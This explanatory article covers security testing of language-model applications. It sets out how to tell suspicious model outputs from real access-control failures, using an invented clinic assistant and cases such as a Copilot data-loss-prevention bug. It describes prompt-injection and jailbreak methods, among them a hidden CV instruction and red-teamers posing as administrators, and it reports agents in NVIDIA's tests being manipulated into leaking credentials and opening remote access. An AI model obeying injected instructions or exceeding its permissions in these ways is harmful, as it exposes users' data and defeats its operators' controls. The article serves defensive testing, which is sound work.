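# Suspicious Model Outputs and Reproducible Control Failures in AI Security Testing

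## The application, its security controls and the four possible cases

Security testing of language-model applications checks whether software built around a language model, such as a customer-service chatbot or an email assistant, follows its owner's rules about who may read, change or do what. Most of it is ordinary application security. The model is the unusual component, because it writes fluent text that a tester can easily mistake for evidence. A chatbot may print what looks like another customer's home address even though it never had access to one. It may also give a user an unremarkable summary of a document that the software should never have opened.

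A *suspicious output* is text from a model that suggests a security problem but does not by itself show one. A *control failure* occurs when the application breaks a stated rule because the control meant to enforce it was absent, bypassed or wrong. Either can happen without the other, so a tester who has read only the model's answer does not yet know whether a control failed.

### The parts of an application

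In an invented example, a clinic offers its patients an assistant on its website. A patient signs in and asks about an appointment, a prescription or a blood test. The assistant answers from that patient's record and can also send messages, such as a copy of a result to the patient's own email address.

The *model* only takes in text and produces text. The clinic's developers begin every conversation with a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions ("answer only from the record; do not offer diagnoses"). The model contains no information about individual patients, so the application's code fetches passages from the clinic's database and adds them alongside the question. These passages are the *retrieved documents*, and developers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Tools* are functions that the application can run when the model outputs a request for them.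 This application has one, which sends a message. The *user session* is the application's record of who has signed in, and ordinary login code creates it before any text reaches the model.

To request a message, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the function and the recipient. The application's code then either sends the message or doesn't. Code also runs the database query for retrieval, whatever the conversation contains. The clinic's software therefore has at least two *enforcement points*, places where it can allow or block a request: the retrieval query and the tool call.

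### Varying answers, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some element of chance. A different pick early in the answer can change the rest of it, so the same question can get a sound reply one day and a strange one the next. The reply may also differ because the supplier has changed the model or the database has returned different passages. *Input threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, advises developers to log the input, model version and settings together with the response, because the response alone proves little.

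The token-by-token mechanism also explains *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. Without accessing the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the model reads the instruction in a document, email or web page. In *direct* prompt injection, the user types the instruction.

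David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn web developers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database engine to treat the field's contents as a command. Models have no equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data as one run of text and predict the next token from all of it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using privileges the outsider lacks.

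A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Ho's article for Microsoft, *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, applies the word to direct prompt attacks generally, while OWASP reserves it for attacks on the model's safety training. The narrower sense is more useful to a tester, because a jailbreak in that sense often harms nobody's data. OWASP points out that the answer goes to the person who typed the prompt, and other users are unaffected unless they share a context with the attacker. If someone coaxes the invented clinic's assistant into writing an obscene poem, the clinic has a *content issue*, an unwanted output that involves no unauthorised access or action. OWASP cites the delivery company DPD's chatbot in 2024 as an example of the embarrassment this can cause. Ho's example of an indirect attack is more serious,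 because an email assistant follows a hidden prompt and reveals confidential data.

Practitioners take prompt injection seriously, perhaps more seriously than the evidence warrants. OWASP ranked it first for the third year running in its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few incidents have been recorded. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency came next, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency roughly means giving a system more power to act than its task needs.

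### Controls in code and controls in the model

A *security control* is a mechanism meant to enforce a stated rule about who may read, change or do what. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for ways of containing a model that may be working against its operators. That is a different subject.) The invented clinic has two rules:

- **Rule 1:** a session may retrieve only the signed-in patient's records.
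- **Rule 2:** messages go only to addresses on that patient's file.

The clinic can enforce both rules in code. For Rule 1, the retrieval query takes the patient's identifier from the session, never from the conversation, so the database returns no one else's data. For Rule 2, the message function compares the recipient with the addresses on file and does not send the message if there is no match. This comparison works the same way even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

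The clinic can instead rely on the model. The developers can write "never discuss other patients" in the system prompt, count on the model's trained tendency to refuse improper requests, or add a *judge*, a second model or classifier that labels the first one's output as safe or unsafe. These measures take little effort to add and stop many bad outputs. But each depends on how a model responds to text, some of which an attacker can write.

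NVIDIA has a team that tests AI agents (assistants that can act through tools) by attacking them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that, over six months of these assessments, the defence the team met most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes backed by a judge. The team concluded that such defences "inherit the same probabilistic, unreliable behavior" as the model. It recommends deterministic controls outside the model as the first line of defence, starting with permissions that match those of the person using the agent. This reasoning does not depend on success rates, but the post covers only one team's experience and gives no such rates, so it does not show how much protection a good system prompt provides.

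Microsoft (2025) divides its own defences against indirect prompt injection in the same way. Its probabilistic defences include hardened system prompts and Spotlighting, a technique that marks off untrusted text for the model. Its deterministic defences block known methods of data exfiltration. Microsoft also advises developers to combine the two kinds and to design their systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

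OWASP sorts the available protections into seven layers and notes a flaw in nearly every one. Models remain easy to mislead despite training and system prompts. Filters miss new phrasings and raise false alarms. Automated oversight, such as an alarm when an email summariser starts sending a thousand emails, reacts only once the behaviour has begun. Human approval relies partly on code, which can hold a message back until a person clicks "yes", and partly on people, who stop reading the requests when they approve harmless ones all day. The remaining layers limit the application to the rights of the user it serves, then to those its task needs, then to those it needs at that moment. David C describes a simple version of the last idea, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.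 The invented clinic's assistant would then lose its message tool whenever it read a letter from outside. This is stricter than Rule 2 and would annoy some patients.

A sentence in a system prompt counts as a control if the developers mean it to enforce a rule. If the model ignores the sentence, the outcome depends on whether another control enforces the same rule. Suppose the model ignores "never message outside addresses" and produces a tool call to message a stranger. If the message function blocks the call, nobody has broken Rule 2, and the tool call is a suspicious output but not a control failure. If the sentence was the clinic's only defence, the message goes out and the control has failed.

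Code can be trusted to enforce only the rules its programmers wrote, and only at the points where they put them. In some of NVIDIA's tests, restrictions on outgoing network traffic kept the team from sending credentials out directly. But the model could still read the credentials, and the team got them out through the chat window. The team's most common finding was agents with no access control at all, which held one employee's credentials and served any authorised user of the internal network.

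### Four cases

An output can look odd or ordinary, and a control can hold or fail. The two vary independently, which gives four cases.

| Output | Control | What it amounts to | In the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Holds | A false alarm for security, possibly a content issue | The assistant makes up a diagnosis for the patient's neighbour; the query returned only the patient's own record |
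| Odd | Fails | A control failure with a visible symptom | The assistant quotes another patient's letter, which the query had fetched |
| Ordinary | Fails | A control failure that nobody can see in the answer | The query fetches two patients' records; the answer draws on the right one |
| Ordinary | Holds | Normal operation | The patient asks for her own appointment and gets it |

Anyone can fill in the first column by reading the answer. The second needs evidence from the system.

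NVIDIA's credentials illustrate odd output with a failed control: the chat window displayed secrets that no user should have been able to obtain. For odd output with the control holding, there is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and a viral joke video about it leaking layoffs. As John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains, Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. Security experts worry about how much that turns out to be. An employee who came upon a real layoff plan this way would be right to be startled, and yet the access control would have done exactly what its settings required. The fault would lie with whoever left the file open to the whole company. (Had the company also laid down that only the personnel department may read such plans, then those settings would break that rule,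 and the same event would count as a control failure. Much depends on which rule one has in mind.)

### Ordinary output, failed control: the Copilot error CW1226324

Testers are most likely to miss the case in which a control fails but the answer looks ordinary. Copilot Chat was a clear example in early 2026. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label an email "Confidential" and set a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy that bars Copilot from processing emails with that label. For a time, Copilot Chat processed some of them anyway. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, in service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an account by specialists who write for administrators. Other folders seem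 to have been unaffected.

A user who asked Copilot to sum up where a negotiation stood would have received an accurate summary of emails she had written herself. Nothing in it would have looked wrong, so only someone who remembered the label and knew what the policy should have done with it would have had grounds for complaint. The fault also needed no attacker. By contrast, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that exposed emails to theft through crafted links and prompt injection. Microsoft has since patched that flaw.

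A Microsoft spokesperson told the trade press that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", as ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports. In the same statement, Microsoft conceded that it had designed Copilot to exclude protected content and that Copilot had not done so. The rule on who may open a mailbox held, by Microsoft's account, but the application broke the rule on what Copilot may process. Microsoft can call the DLP policies "intact" in the sense that nobody had altered the settings, but the software did not apply them to two folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those folders, including other people's incoming messages,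 so the exposed text may not have been the user's alone.

It is unclear how long the fault lasted. Customers first reported it on 21 January, but it may have begun earlier. Some coverage treats that date as the start, while Office 365 IT Pros wondered whether the fault had been there all along. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. According to Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the error had affected.

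This control was implemented in code, as NVIDIA and the NCSC recommend, and it failed for an ordinary reason. Office 365 IT Pros says that checking Sent Items looks like an easy test to run before release, since every confidential email sent ends up there. Office 365 IT Pros ran such a test after the fix arrived, sending a labelled message about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about it. Copilot answered that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. In a separate notice, Microsoft told administrators that users will see a standard message whenever a DLP policy keeps content from Copilot. A user who expects that message and doesn't see it can report its absence.

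### What hangs on the difference

The right-hand side of the table determines who has to deal with a problem and how soon. If the fictional clinic's assistant makes up a neighbour's diagnosis, the product team can reword the system prompt or try another model, and the change can probably wait for the next release. If the query fetches other patients' records, the engineers who maintain the database code have to fix it immediately, and someone has to find out who received whose records.

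Confusing the two is harmful in both directions. A clinic that mistakes an invention for a leak may shut down a working service and alarm its patients over a breach that never happened. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the query really is at fault, but the product team assumes the model made up the answer and adds "do not mention other patients" to the system prompt. The odd answers may well stop while the query keeps fetching the wrong records, which would hide the control failure.

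The invented clinic now has two such puzzles. A patient asks about her latest blood test, and the reply includes a potassium result of 5.9 mmol/L for a Mr Pritchard, whom she has never heard of. Soon afterwards, a tester signs in as a made-up patient whose record contains a letter with a planted instruction, and the assistant produces a tool call that would send a message to an outside address that is not in the record. The potassium result bears on Rule 1 and the message on Rule 2. So far, the clinic knows only that both outputs are odd. The potassium result may have come from Mr Pritchard's record, or the assistant may have made it up. The message function may have blocked the call, or it may occasionally let one through.

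## Stating the control and its pass-fail rule before testing

The invented clinic must decide what counts as a control failure before it can say whether Mr Pritchard's potassium result or the message to an outside address is one. An aim such as "the assistant must not leak data" is too vague to help. One tester might call the potassium result a leak because it names another patient, while another might first want to know whether Mr Pritchard exists. Both might overlook a query that fetched his record if the answer never mentioned him, because nothing leaked in the everyday sense.

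### Testing an attack and testing a control

An explainer from SC Media opens with an AI agent that searches an organisation's internal documents. The agent had passed its vulnerability scan, and prompt injection tests had confirmed that the model wouldn't run malicious code or reveal credentials. It nevertheless returned classified files to people with no right to read them. Nobody had tested whether the retrieval system kept to each user's permissions when a query was worded to get round them. (SC Media names no organisation, so the case is probably an illustration.)

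The scan could show that certain known attacks did not work against the agent. A test of the control would instead have asked for documents outside the user's permissions and checked that the retrieval system returned none. SC Media notes that the two tests can use the same hostile prompts but differ in what the tester sets out to prove, and it recommends running both.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the control. If a tester at the clinic asks for Mr Pritchard's results and the assistant declines, the attack has failed, but the query may still have fetched his record.

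### The six parts of a control statement

A testable statement names the rule, the enforcement point, the attacker's starting access, the forbidden event, the evidence that would show it occurred, and the verdict rule. The two statements for the invented clinic could read as follows.

| Part | Rule 1: retrieval | Rule 2: messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A session may retrieve only the signed-in patient's records | Messages go only to addresses on that patient's file |
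| Enforcement point | The database query, which takes the patient's identifier from the session | The message function, which compares the recipient with the addresses on file before sending |
| Attacker's starting access | An ordinary patient account, with freedom to type anything into the chat | No account, but the ability to get a letter into a patient's record; the patient then uses the assistant normally |
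| Forbidden event | The query returns any passage from another patient's record, whether or not the answer uses it | The function sends a message to an address that was not on the patient's file when the session began |
| Evidence | The database's log of what each query returned, compared with the login record and the original patient records | The mail server's log, compared with a copy of the patient's addresses made before the test |
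| Verdict rule | Fail: one forbidden event. Pass: every planned query ran, the log covers them all, and it contains no such event. Inconclusive: anything else | Fail: one forbidden event. Pass: the function received every planned request to write to an outside address, the log covers the whole test, and it contains no such message. Inconclusive: anything else |

The enforcement point can change the verdict. *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026), from ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, states that a passage the user may not read "should never be returned", and that filtering it out later is not enough. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires retrieval itself to apply the access controls of the source data. It separately requires the application to filter retrieved passages by the requester's permissions before the model receives them.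 Suppose the clinic's query fetches Mr Pritchard's record and a filter drops it before it reaches the model. That run meets FINOS's filtering requirement but breaks ISC2's principle. It also breaks Rule 1, because the clinic used the word "retrieve" in that rule.

Amazon Web Services advises developers to check permissions at the original data source and not to rely on intermediate systems. A search index may store its own label for the patient each passage belongs to, and that label can be wrong. A tester who checked the log only against those labels would repeat any errors in them, so the evidence for Rule 1 includes the original records.

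Specifying the attacker's starting access keeps the test relevant to the control. Someone with the database administrator's password can read every record, so assuming that access would not test the query. Testers can also assume too little access. SC Media warns against trying hostile instructions only in the chat window, because an application also builds its prompts from retrieved documents and other systems' responses. The attacker in the Rule 2 statement does not use the chat.

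The forbidden event has to be something that happens in the system, so a tool call alone does not break Rule 2.

The rule includes the phrase "when the session began" because SC Media also warns about chains of individually permitted actions that together go beyond what the designers intended. If the clinic later gave the assistant a tool for updating contact details, a planted letter could make it add the attacker's address to the file and then write to that address. The message function would send the message because the address was on file. Checking against the address on file at the start of the session catches this. It would also count a message to a patient who had just corrected her own address as a failure, so the clinic would have to rewrite the rule before adding such a tool.

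Testers also need to know the real data, because otherwise they cannot tell a real disclosure from a plausible invention. For this reason, *Output Handling and Downstream Trust*, part of the security firm AppSec Labs' test catalogue, requires two accounts with distinct data in its test for sensitive information in responses. Each test in the catalogue has an objective, a method, prerequisites and a description of a positive result. These overlap with much of the six parts, but they do not establish what to conclude when the evidence is missing.

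### One forbidden event or a maximum rate

A control enforced in code fails if a single forbidden event occurs, however many clean runs surround it. A correct check of whether an address is on the patient's file gives the same result every time. If one message goes to an address that isn't on file, there are circumstances in which the check does not work, and an attacker who discovers them can use them again. The circumstances may be rare; perhaps the software mixes up two sessions when the website is busy. But engineers can still find and repair the defect, so there is no reason to tolerate it at a low rate. If the clinic's assistant handled 2,000 questions a day and its query fetched the wrong patient's record once in 10,000, this would happen every five days on average.

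Rule 2 concerns how the message function handles a request to write to an outside address. The model may generate such a request in one run out of fifty, but that rate is a separate measurement of the model's behavior.

A control that depends on the model's behaviour needs a different rule. The clinic's system prompt includes the instruction "do not offer diagnoses". Nobody can promise that a model will follow it every time, so a rule that failed the control on one lapse would fail it sooner or later, and the clinic would learn little. The usable rule is a maximum *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. With *k* successes in *n* attempts, the control passes if *k/n* is no higher than a limit fixed in advance. For example:

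> The assistant offers a diagnosis in at most 2 per cent of runs when each of the 200 listed prompts is run five times against the current model and system prompt. Two clinicians judge the answers without knowing which prompt produced each one.

That allows 20 diagnoses in 1,000 runs. (How many runs are needed for a reliable rate is a statistical question, which comes up again with repeated trials.) The list of prompts matters as much as the limit. Suppose 190 of the prompts never work and the other ten work 40 per cent of the time. Those ten produce 20 diagnoses in their 50 runs, so the overall rate is exactly 2 per cent and the control passes, even though anyone who finds one of the ten will succeed two times in five. A team could also lower its rate by adding weak prompts to the list. The clinic can guard against this by fixing the list before the test and adding a second limit, such as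 no more than one success in five runs for any single prompt.

### Why "inconclusive" has to be a verdict

Suppose the tester runs the planted-letter test twenty times, and each time the model ignores the letter and produces no tool call, so no message goes out. If the only options were "pass" and "fail", the tester would have to record a pass, and the clinic would believe that its message function had blocked twenty attempts when it had received none. The result is evidence about how the model behaved that day, but it is inconclusive about the control. To test the control, the tester can send requests to the function another way, such as by writing the tool call by hand.

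Missing evidence has the same effect. If someone had switched off the database log, a run in which the query fetched two patients' records would look the same as a run in which it fetched one. An untested component earlier in the chain can also make the result misleading. SC Media treats the identity and authorisation layer as a prerequisite and calls retrieval results unreliable unless that layer has been verified separately. At the clinic, a fault in the login code could attach Mr Pritchard's identifier to another patient's session. The query would then fetch Mr Pritchard's records as designed, and a tester who compared the log only with that session would find that they matched.

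People can dismiss unwelcome results as "inconclusive", so the statement should also specify when that label applies. If other evidence establishes that a forbidden event occurred, a gap in one log does not make the result inconclusive. For example, if the message arrives in the tester's own outside mailbox, Rule 2 has failed regardless of what the mail server's log contains.

### Why the rule has to come first

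A tester who writes the rule after seeing the output can nearly always find one to suit it. "Any mention of another patient is a failure" sounds reasonable once the potassium result is on the screen, but it would fail the clinic's query even if the model had invented Mr Pritchard. A developer who wants to finish might prefer "it only counts if the value is correct", which would excuse a real leak in which the model had slightly garbled the value.

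Choosing the pass-fail rule after testing can produce a misleading result even when the tester acts in good faith. Suppose a tester tries twenty definitions of a leak on a harmless output, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging it. If the chances are independent, at least one definition will flag it about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A rule based on a failure rate is just as easy to adjust. After measuring 3 per cent, a team may decide that 5 per cent was always the sensible limit, or that the worst prompts were unrealistic and should be removed.

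A written rule that Copilot must not process any labelled item, in any folder, would have made it harder for Microsoft to call its policies "intact" after the Copilot error.

Sometimes a strange output reveals a missing rule. The tester should then write the rule and test it on fresh runs, without counting the original output as a result. If a real patient's data has leaked in the meantime, the clinic has to deal with the leak whether or not its statement covered the case.

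### What NIST and OWASP ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general method for assessing controls in information systems of all kinds. The current revision is *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), which had a patch release in November 2023. When NIST announced the revision, it said the procedures serve to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. A control could meet the first condition and miss the others. For example, the clinic's query might filter on the patient's identifier, as the design requires, and still return the wrong records.

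The assessor derives "determination statements" from each control and judges each statement either satisfied or other than satisfied, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*, a compliance firm's summary. The firm's summary of the reporting rules, *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 53A-E*, adds that readers of the report must be able to judge the basis for the findings as well as the findings themselves. "Other than satisfied" is broader than "failed" and would also cover a control that the assessor was unable to judge. For an AI application, it is better to keep failed controls and inconclusive tests separate, because engineers have to fix a failed control, while the tester has to resolve an inconclusive test.

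OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. The guide offers repeatable test cases for four layers of an AI system: application, model, infrastructure and data. According to OWASP's list of files, the application tests cover prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. Because the guide addresses trustworthiness in general, including bias and misinformation, a tester who uses its cases still has to work out which results concern a security control and which are content issues.

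The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is closer to a list of rules. Version 1.0, the latest stable edition, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and OWASP sorts them into three levels of assurance. Level 2 is for customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, which would include the clinic's. One requirement reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", which an auditor can check against a schedule and a log. According to *序文*, the preface to a working draft in a partly Japanese edition, every requirement begins with "Verify that", and the drafters left out anything that testing, inspection or audit could not settle objectively. They also left out general application security, such as session management, which an older OWASP standard covers, so the clinic would need that standard for its login code and AISVS for much of the rest. *OWASP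 AISVS 1.0*, a guide by the security consultant Beard, describes requirements for agents with tools, including authorisation at the time of each action and human approval for high-impact ones.

A requirement of this kind supplies the rule and sometimes the enforcement point. OWASP cannot know who might attack a particular clinic or which events its mail server records, so the clinic has to fill in the remaining parts.

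### Does an instruction to the model count as a control?

Practitioners disagree about whether a sentence in a system prompt counts as a security control. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2025 list of risks, says that developers should not use the system prompt as a security control, and that authorisation checks should happen outside the model, in a deterministic way that an auditor can examine. The 2026 list may be a little milder. SC Media reports that, according to the list, a system prompt should not be the *sole* control for authorisation or policy. That would leave room for it as one layer among several, but SC Media is paraphrasing, and OWASP may not have meant to change its position. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, urged developers to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled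 and to put enforceable controls around what it can reach and do. By contrast, the assessment company LatticeFlow AI includes "Constrain Model Behaviour via System Prompt" among seven controls against prompt injection in its own catalogue, based on OWASP's list.

NVIDIA's findings of July 2026 support the strict view. When its testers exploited an agent, they usually found at least one of four faults: no control over who could use the agent, tools that allowed it to run arbitrary code, no restriction on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys stored as plain text within its reach. All four concern what the agent *can* do, and rewording its instructions would fix none of them. The testers often got past instructions just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote access to its machine.

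Judges tend to approve commands such as `npm install`, which fetches and installs software packages, because programmers use them routinely. But if an attacker chooses the package, the same command runs the attacker's code. Restricting the environment worked better, though it did not make the agents safe. Blocking outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

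This seems decisive for Rules 1 and 2, because the database contains the fact that settles each case (whose record it is, which addresses are on file) and code can look it up. If the clinic had only a sentence in the system prompt to enter under "enforcement point", it would have found a serious weakness before running any tests.

"Do not offer diagnoses" is harder to enforce, because no field in the database marks a sentence as a diagnosis. A filter could block the names of diseases, but then the assistant could not tell a diabetic patient when her next diabetes check is due, and "your kidneys are probably struggling" would still get through. The clinic can only instruct the model, perhaps add a judge, and measure how often the two together fail. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), a research paper from the SANS security institute, argues for using automated tests while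 developers are still building the system to find out how well such guidelines withstand prompt injection. The clinic could use these tests to compare two wordings of its instruction, or to notice that a new model follows the old wording less well.

NVIDIA's testers kept changing their approach until something worked, whereas a fixed list of prompts stays the same, so a 2 per cent failure rate on the list may greatly understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. That rate would be a poor basis for protecting medical records. It may be acceptable for an instruction whose occasional failure gives a patient an unwanted opinion about her kidneys, but the clinic's doctors should set the limit, since a wrong diagnosis can do harm without any breach of security.

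## Finding out where a suspicious output came from

The clinic in the invented example still has to find out where Mr Pritchard's potassium result came from. A leak is only one of at least seven possible explanations for text like this.

### Seven explanations

| Explanation | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | Nothing directly; the case grows stronger as searches of the data, the prompt and the logs come up empty | The text matches a real record in a detail too specific to guess |
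| The model memorised it in training | The same model produces the same text outside the application, with no documents supplied | The data came into being after the model's training ended |
| It is public information | The text is on an open web page, and the application's log shows that a search fetched that page | The matching detail exists only in a private record |
| It comes from the user's own history or context | The text is in the user's earlier chats, saved memories or files | A new account with no history or files gets the same text |
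| It is a simulated tool result | The answer displays a tool's output, but the application's log contains no such call | The log contains the call, with the same output |
| A cache or session mixed up two requests | The text matches a different request and is absent from the prompt for this one | The text still appears with every cache off and only one user on the system |
| The application broke an access rule | The log shows that it fetched a record this user may not read | Complete logs of every route to the data show only records this user may read |

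A tester has to infer that a model invented something from failing to find it elsewhere, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the search. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) lists gaps and falsehoods in the training data, overconfident probabilities and randomness in token selection among the causes of invention. An early mistake can also lead to more mistakes, because the model continues from its own text. Invented data can therefore be long, detailed and consistent, so these qualities are not evidence that the data is real.

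Memorised text and public text overlap, because models learn largely from public pages and sometimes repeat long passages word for word. Dates often help to rule out memorisation. For example, the results of a blood test from last Tuesday cannot have been in the training data of a model finished in the spring.

A suspicious output may come from the user's own history, which is easy to overlook because people forget what they once typed or which files they shared. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* explains that a model keeps no memory of past conversations by itself, so an application that seems to remember has a separate module that retrieves earlier exchanges and passes them to the model. TechRadar's *Is Google Gemini trained on Google Docs* describes an independent game developer who suspected that Gemini had learned his unreleased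 plans from his documents, after a friend got it to describe them. The friend could not get the same answer again. TechRadar thought it equally possible that the developer had unknowingly given Gemini or the friend access, and did not rule out that Gemini had made up the answer or taken a hint from earlier prompts. A copy of the full prompt, including anything a memory module had added, would have narrowed down the possible sources.

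It also helps if the application records where a memory came from when saving it. "Establish intent and provenance before persistence" is the first design principle in Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), which draws on cases that outside researchers reported to the company.

Caches are harder to investigate from outside. Applications and model suppliers store finished answers or partly processed prompts to avoid repeating work, and a fault in storing or retrieving them can return one request's text in response to another. A post on Google's developer forum, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, shows how much a customer can find out about a suspected fault of this kind. The developer used Gemini to write investment profiles, supplying a new research file each time. Two runs on the same preferred stock, an hour and fifty minutes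 apart, received files with different figures, including a share price of $14.23 in the first and $14.26 in the second. Yet 20 of the 24 fields in the second profile were identical to those in the first, including one that quoted $14.23.

The developer searched the second outgoing request and found none of the first run's figures in it. The developer's code kept no cache, and the library that forwarded the requests had its cache switched off. Google had not simply sent the same reply twice, because the two responses had different identifiers and token counts, and neither reported a cache hit. Oddly, one pair of runs 26 minutes apart produced distinct outputs, while another pair matched after three days. The developer could not investigate further without Google's logs, and the fault remains unconfirmed. Even if it is real, the figures came from the developer's own earlier request, so the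 incident did not expose another customer's data.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same output. An answer may contain both a real address from the user's saved memories and an invented password, so a tester has to trace each item separately.

### A stranger's notebook from the Gemini API

Researchers at a bot-detection company ran into the same limit when they tested whether the Gemini API, which programs use to send requests to Gemini, leaks prompts between users. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes how they deliberately triggered an error and got back what looked like someone else's coding prompt. It contained a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. The code classified film reviews as positive or negative, and one of its outputs included a folder path containing a person's first name.

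hCaptcha notes that output like this from a conventional API would often be enough to confirm a leak. Because this API was generative, the researchers first had to consider whether the model had made the output up. None of their test prompts had anything to do with code or machine learning, and they would have expected invented output to stay closer to the subject of the prompts. The error they had triggered could also plausibly have caused a memory fault, in which a program returns the wrong piece of stored data. Both points favoured a leak. To check whether the model was repeating memorised training data, they then searched the web for the distinctive parts of the notebook. They found no identical strings, which counts against word-for-word repetition of a public page but does not exclude a blend of several.

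They then examined the notebook as code and found that much of it could not have run as shown. It imports a module called `sklearn.naive_identity_matrix`, which doesn't exist. It displays the dimensions of a table with 40,000 rows and 146,144 columns, or about 5.8 billion numbers, which would take up about 47 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Most computers would have failed while creating this table, but the notebook runs out of memory only later, when it tries to train on the data. It also gives an accuracy score for a classifier whose training had apparently just failed.

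hCaptcha sets out the other side as well. People edit notebooks after running them and paste together pieces of different runs, which produces contradictions of this sort. Some of the figures also fit a well-known set of 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive, although a model could have picked those up from public examples.

Careless editing is unlikely to explain the non-existent module, so a model probably wrote at least part of the notebook. The notebook could still have been another customer's real prompt, because many people paste model-written code into their prompts. Its mistakes are therefore better evidence of who wrote it than of how it reached the researchers.

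hCaptcha points out that a supplier such as Google has error logs for the test account and probably stores users' prompts, or at least hashes of them (short fingerprints computed from the text), so it could check whether anyone had ever sent this long and unusual notebook. hCaptcha reported its findings to Google, which could not reproduce the behaviour and eventually concluded that the text might be a hallucination. hCaptcha accepts that this is possible. By the clinic's standards, the verdict is inconclusive. hCaptcha's post does not mention whether Google searched its stored prompts, and failing to reproduce the output is weaker evidence than such a search, because a memory fault may depend on whose request the server is handling at the time.

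### Canaries

A tester who controls the data can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a *canary*, a unique random string, in the protected data beforehand. If the string appears somewhere else, the data has moved. In the invented clinic, the procedure could run as follows.

1. **Generate the string.** A cryptographic random-number generator supplies 128 random bits, which the tester writes as 32 hexadecimal characters, such as `7c1e90b45da2f8036b9e41c7d05a3f82`. "SECRET-TEST-1" will not do, because a model might produce it unprompted. A "random" string from a language model is a poor choice for the same reason.
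2. **Plant it.** The tester puts the string in a made-up patient's record, in a field that the assistant would naturally quote, such as a laboratory reference number. Every record gets its own canary, so that the string also identifies the record it came from.
3. **Keep the list apart.** The tester notes where each canary went and stores the list where the application cannot read it. Nobody types a canary into the chat, since its later appearance would then prove nothing.
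4. **Check that it can appear.** The tester signs in as the patient who owns the record and asks for the reference number. If the assistant will not print the canary even then, its absence elsewhere means little.
5. **Try to get it from another account.** The tester signs in as a different patient and attempts to reach the record, by asking for it outright and by less direct means.
6. **Search for it.** The search covers answers, tool calls and outgoing messages, and it includes encoded forms. Attackers often encode what they steal, and a search for the plain string would miss it.

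The length of the string is what makes a coincidence implausible. Each bit has two possible values, so 128 bits have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible combinations. (A hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, and 16³² is the same number.) Suppose a machine had made a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang, some 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago. It would have made about 4.4 × 10²⁹ guesses, and its chance of having hit one particular canary would be

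4.4 × 10²⁹ ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹,

or roughly one in 800 million. Planting a thousand canaries would raise the chance of hitting any of them a thousandfold at most, and no clinic's assistant will produce anything like that many guesses. The calculation relies on the randomness of the canary alone. A language model guesses in a far from random way, but if it has never received the string, its habits give it no advantage.

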